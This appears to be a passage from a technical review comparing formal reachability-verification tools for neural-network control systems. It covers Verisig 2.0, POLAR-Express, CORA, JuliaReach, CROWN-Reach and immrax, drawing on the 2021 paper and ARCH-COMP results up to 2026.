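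Larger networks took longer to verify. The 200-neuron network has about 130 times as many weights as the 16-neuron one, and verifying it on one core took 83 times as long.

The magnitude of the weights matters too. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), which proposes a different approach, tests Verisig 2.0 on larger networks with initial weights drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The computed sets were very loose on every benchmark tested except B4, and on Tora the error grew so large that the tool could not finish. Such weights have an average magnitude of about 0.08, so a weighted sum of 100 inputs can have a remainder eight times as wide as that of any single input.

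### How fair was the comparison?

Verisig 2.0 differs from the first Verisig in at least three ways: preconditioning, shrink wrapping, and new network code with its own data structures. Ivanov and colleagues never ran it with one of these switched off, so their explanations for the braking cars and B1 are plausible but untested. *POLAR* includes the kind of experiment that would test them. The tool's developers tried its two new techniques on a quadrotor, separately and together. For one starting set, the first technique cut the remainder from 0.0018 to 0.00022, while the second cut it only to 0.0017.

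Ivanov and colleagues also ran the competing tools themselves, and the results of such tools depend heavily on their settings. Huang and colleagues tell ReachNN* users to choose an error bound to suit each system. Halving the tolerated sampling error multiplies the number of samples by 16 when there are four inputs, as in Tora. When Huang and colleagues tested Tora with sigmoid in 2020, they stopped after 77 seconds without a proof, whereas Ivanov and colleagues got a proof after 13,402 seconds.

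The first Verisig's running times vary. In 2019, Huang and colleagues used its original version to prove the two Tora cases in 34 and 35 seconds, faster than Verisig 2.0 on 40 cores. The newer version took 134 and 136 seconds in the 2021 experiments. A slower processor may account for some of the difference and finer settings for the rest, but the 2021 paper doesn't list the settings.

Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that NNV is optimised for ReLU networks. Its 13 failures therefore show that it was unsuited to these problems, but they are weak evidence of its general quality.

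The group published its code and a package for reproducing the results, which counts in the comparison's favour. The paper also has a "functional" badge from the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV), where it appeared. Under CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* rules, the badge means that reviewers found the software documented, consistent, complete and possible to run. The evaluation should take no more than 3 to 5 hours, with simpler benchmarks where the full set would take longer. Verisig 2.0's proofs take about 3 hours in total on one core, but the first Verisig's racing car run alone takes 14 hours, so the badge doesn't mean that anyone repeated the whole comparison.

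*POLAR* offers a better check because its developers include people who built ReachNN* and had good reason to run it well. They repeated 14 of the 17 cases with Verisig 2.0 on one core of a slower machine and got the same verdict every time, including the Unknown for B2 with tanh. Most runs took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as in 2021, though the braking cars took 3.3 times as long. Running ReachNN* on Tora with sigmoid required a second machine with more memory and took 13,350 seconds, within 1% of the time Ivanov and colleagues reported. They couldn't prove any of the cases with NNV either.

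## Competition results and later tools, 2021 to 2026

Tool developers also compare their tools at ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for software that verifies continuous and hybrid systems. Since 2019 it has had a category for plants with neural-network controllers. The teams agree on a set of benchmarks, run their own tools and publish a joint report. Because each team runs its own tool, the competition avoids a weakness of the 2021 experiments, in which Ivanov and colleagues ran the competing tools themselves.

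The reports don't rank the tools. Until 2022 each team used its own machine, so times from those years are only roughly comparable. Since 2023 the organisers have run every entry on the same server.

### Verisig in the competition

The first version of Verisig entered the competition in 2019. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes five benchmarks, all with ReLU networks. The Pennsylvania group trained tanh networks as substitutes for two of them and had no results for the other three. The two were the braking cars and a cart that balances a pole, whose controller always pushes left or right at full force. The number of possible sequences of pushes grows exponentially, and the group could verify only the first half second of the cart's motion. That took 100 runs averaging 947 seconds each, or about 26 hours. The other two entrants, NNV and Dutta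 and colleagues' tool Sherlock, had no results for the cart.

The group did not enter in 2020 but returned in 2021 with a version of Verisig that used preconditioning and shrink wrapping. The *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2021) lists seven benchmarks, of which Verisig could attempt only two because it still needed smooth activation functions.

Verisig again needed a substitute tanh network for the braking cars. The gap between the cars had to stay above 10 m plus the distance driven in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 m at 30 m/s. Verisig proved this for the full 5 seconds, but from a much smaller initial set than the official one. The lead car started between 90 and 91 m instead of 90 and 110 m, and the ranges of both cars' speeds were a quarter as wide. (The report prints the lead car's speed as "[32,30.05]", presumably a misprint for 32 to 32.05 m/s.) Covering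 the official set with pieces of this size would take 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 runs. If each took 529 seconds, as in the 2021 paper on 40 cores, the proof would take about 47 hours.

JuliaReach, a new entrant, proved safety from the full official set in half a second on a laptop processor. It analysed a different network, so its result isn't directly comparable with Verisig's, but the difference in scale is large. Verisig's progress since 2019 also looks modest on this benchmark. The only change in its initial set was that the rear car's starting position could vary by 1 m instead of 0.5 m.

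The second benchmark, Tora, had a version with a sigmoid network that Verisig could analyse without modification. Johnson and colleagues show the reachable sets Verisig computed and credit preconditioning and shrink wrapping for keeping them tight. They do not report a running time or state whether Verisig verified the property, although the 2021 paper lists a proof for a sigmoid Tora network. NNV's developers analysed the same competition network and got Unknown, even though they used a smaller initial set than the benchmark proposed. NNV had also failed on Tora in the 2021 paper, and its own developers' result makes it unlikely that Ivanov and colleagues had simply chosen bad settings.

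Verisig does not seem to have entered again. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and POLAR, and the four entrants in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Entrants normally co-author the reports, but nobody from the Verisig team is an author of the 2023, 2024 or 2025 reports. The 2026 report does not explain Verisig's absence. ReLU networks in the benchmarks can't fully explain it, since at least four of the 12 benchmarks in 2026 have networks with sigmoid or tanh hidden layers. The absence isn't evidence of failure, because NNV and POLAR were also missing in 2026, and Le and colleagues were still extending Verisig 2.0 that year.

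### Range or dependence

The newer tools differ mainly in what they pass from the network to the plant. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) divides them into two groups. Some bound only the range of the states and commands. Others compute a function, with an error bound, that relates each later state to the initial state.

The difference between tracking dependence and tracking only ranges grows over time. Suppose again that the state starts at 0.1a, with a between −1 and 1, and the controller subtracts half of the state at every step. A tool that tracks dependence gets 0.05a after one step and is within 0.0001 of zero after ten. A tool that tracks only ranges adds ±0.1 and ±0.05, so its set grows by half at every step and reaches about ±5.8 after ten.

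Developers of range-only tools can combine existing software for networks with existing software for plants, and the combination is correct if both parts are. Tracking dependence requires calculations with large polynomials and is often slower. Wang and colleagues classify Verisig 2.0 and their own POLAR-Express as dependence-tracking tools, and NNV, JuliaReach and CORA as range-only. The division isn't quite that sharp, because JuliaReach and CORA both have features meant to limit how much information about dependence they lose.

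JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. A zonotope is a simple case of the star sets that NNV uses:

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ,

in which each α can take any value between −1 and 1. Like other star sets, it passes easily through a layer's weights, but the tool has to convert between the two representations at every control step. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, point out that each conversion loses information about dependence, and that the accumulated error can quickly make the result useless.

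JuliaReach's developers use zonotopes of a special form that convert to Taylor models and back. A Taylor model with a linear polynomial c + Mx and a box as its remainder describes a zonotope exactly. The columns of M supply some of the zonotope's generating vectors g, and each side of the box supplies one more. Only nonlinear terms need an extra bound. When this isn't precise enough, the developers split the initial set. For Tora's ReLU network they used 240 boxes, which took 34 minutes in 2021 and 66 seconds in 2026. The 2026 run used newer software, looser tolerances and a different machine.

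CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses the method in Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues' *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022). A polynomial zonotope can have curved edges because its parameters, the α's, can be multiplied together or raised to powers. If α ranges from −1 to 1, the points (α, α²) form an arc of a parabola, which has no area, whereas the smallest upright box around them has an area of 2. CORA works through the network layer by layer and supports ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. Wang and colleagues still count CORA as a range tool because its parameters are not the variables of the initial state.

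### POLAR and POLAR-Express

POLAR is the tool most similar to Verisig 2.0. Both pass Taylor models through the network layer by layer and use Flow* code for the plant, but they differ in how they approximate each neuron and carry the remainders.

POLAR applies ReachNN's Bernstein polynomials to one neuron at a time instead of to the whole network. A neuron's activation function has a single input, so the number of samples no longer grows exponentially with the number of measurements. The tool can still handle ReLUs.

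POLAR-Express, the 2023 version, has a sharper error bound for ReLUs. On an interval from −1 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree two is

p(x) = ((x + 1)/2)².

Because a ReLU's graph bends upwards, p never falls below it, and the gap is largest at x = 0, where it is p(0) = 0.25. The tool lowers the polynomial by half the gap, which gives p(x) − 0.125 with a remainder of ±0.125, without any sampling. Raising the degree shrinks the remainder only slowly, because a smooth polynomial fits the ReLU's corner poorly. Degree four reduces it to about ±0.094. If the input interval doesn't contain zero, the ReLU is a straight line there and the error is zero.

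For smooth activation functions, POLAR-Express can choose between a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each neuron. It picks the one that leaves the smaller remainder after being combined with the incoming Taylor model, which isn't always the one with the smaller approximation error.

The second change, symbolic remainders, reduces the wrapping effect, as preconditioning does. POLAR-Express stores the original box of errors together with the matrices that later layers apply to it. It multiplies the matrices first and computes an interval only when it needs one. For the diamond's rotation by 45 degrees and back, the two matrices cancel, so the error no longer doubles. The method applies only to the linear part of each layer. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers, but controllers rarely have many layers.

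### Verisig 2.0 against its successors

Wang and colleagues ran Verisig 2.0 on 18 cases with smooth activation functions, using a six-core 2.2 GHz processor. It proved 11 of the properties, disproved three and returned Unknown for four. POLAR-Express settled all 18. The table shows nine cases, with total times in seconds.

| Case | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR-Express | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
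| B2, tanh | Unknown | 1.8 | crashed | Unknown |
| B3, sigmoid | 38 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 17.5 |
| Tora, sigmoid | 24 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 19.5 |
| Mountain Car | 70 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Braking cars, tanh | 1,980 | 2.8 | 3.7 | Unknown |
| Quadrotor, six variables | 961 | 13 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | 46 | 34 | 37 |
| Attitude control | Unknown | 8.6 | 1.9 | 20 |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | Unknown | 529 | unsound | Unknown |

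Where both tools reached a verdict, POLAR-Express was between 8 and 720 times as fast as Verisig 2.0. Wang and colleagues found that the tools were similarly precise in the smaller cases, where their sets almost overlapped. Verisig 2.0 had more trouble with larger systems. Its sets became too loose on docking and attitude control, whose networks have six inputs. On the 12-variable quadrotor, it failed after almost five hours without finishing the first control step.

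Tracking dependence is evidently not enough by itself. CORA and JuliaReach proved the docking and attitude control properties, even though Wang and colleagues class both as range-only tools.

The winning tool's developers produced these figures. They adjusted each tool's settings for every benchmark, aiming for sets of similar tightness, but presumably knew their own software best. Some of the times suggest that Verisig 2.0 was not put at a disadvantage. For example, it took 24 seconds on Tora with sigmoid, compared with 50 when its own developers, Ivanov and colleagues, ran it on 40 cores. They did not test the three largest systems, so the times for those cannot be checked in the same way.

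The comparison also casts doubt on one of the 2021 results. For B5 with sigmoid, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express both disproved the property in 2023, but the 2021 paper reports a proof from the same initial set for a goal that lies inside the 2023 goal. If the network and the time limit were the same, the two verdicts can't both be right. Wang and colleagues don't comment on the conflict. According to a caption in the 2021 paper, the sets for this case miss the goal, so the paper's table may be wrong here.

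More seriously, some simulated runs of the 12-variable quadrotor left the sets that CORA had computed, so any proof based on those sets would have been invalid. Wang and colleagues also found that CORA's results on B5 differed from those of the other tools.

### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives times for a Tora task that closely resembles the one in the 2021 paper. The two tasks have the same initial set and goal, and both networks have three hidden layers of 20 sigmoid neurons. It is unclear whether the weights and the output layer also match.

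| Tool | Time in 2026 (s) | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.146 | updates every 0.5 s |
| CORA | 4.7 | updates every 0.5 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 7.1 | updates every 0.5 s |
| immrax | 0.043 | updates continuously |

All four tools proved the property. Verisig 2.0's times of 50 seconds on 40 cores and 83 seconds on one core were measured on an older Intel processor, while the 2026 server has a 64-core AMD processor. A faster machine is very unlikely to explain the whole difference from JuliaReach, but the timing method might explain some of it. Wang and colleagues found that JuliaReach by default reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up. They counted the first run instead and measured 19.5 seconds on Tora. The 2026 report doesn't specify which run its times come from.

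The immrax figure is for a different problem, because that tool, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of holding it between readings of the plant. This difference can change whether a property holds. In a single-pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved the property, while immrax's developers found a run that violates it under continuous control.

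CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, provides some of the best evidence for tracking dependence. It computes two linear functions of the network's input that bound the output from below and above, and combines them symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models of the plant. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had paired a related network verifier, α,β-CROWN, with Flow* but passed on only the output range. That combination returned Unknown on the Tora benchmark with sigmoid after 218 seconds. CROWN-Reach verified the 2026 version of the benchmark in 7 seconds without splitting the initial set. The machines and software versions differ, but the main change is in what the network analysis passes to the plant analysis.

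The tools still perform differently on a 12-variable quadrotor. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor reaches and holds its target height. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and had to split the problem into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach returned Unknown and succeeded only after its developers made the initial set 100 times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables.

Changing the controller sometimes speeds up verification more than changing the tool. In one benchmark, a robot drives around an obstacle using either of two networks of the same size. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

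### What is still hard

The benchmark networks remain small. Sasaki and colleagues note that none has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The limits on neurons and layers were the same in 2019. The 2021 racing car's controller took 21 laser readings, more inputs than any controller in the 2026 competition. The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the returning tools settled essentially the same cases as the year before. The most notable improvement was in JuliaReach's speed.

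Nobody has solved the competition's docking benchmark. A spacecraft has to keep its speed, in metres per second, below

0.2 + 0.002054 d,

where d is its distance from the target in metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The initial set also leaves very little room for error. At the nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away and its speed may be as high as 0.396 m/s, while the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowers the top speed to 0.198 m/s. The version that three tools proved in 2023 was easier still, with starting positions in a square 2 m wide, instead of 36 m, and a single starting velocity.

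Frequent control steps are another obstacle, because every pass through the network can add error. The controller acts ten times in the Tora task but 500 times in the current cart-and-pole benchmark, which has a control step every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds and requires the cart and pole to be almost motionless by the end. CORA was the only tool to prove any version of this benchmark in 2026. To do so, its developers had to shrink the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four variables, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.
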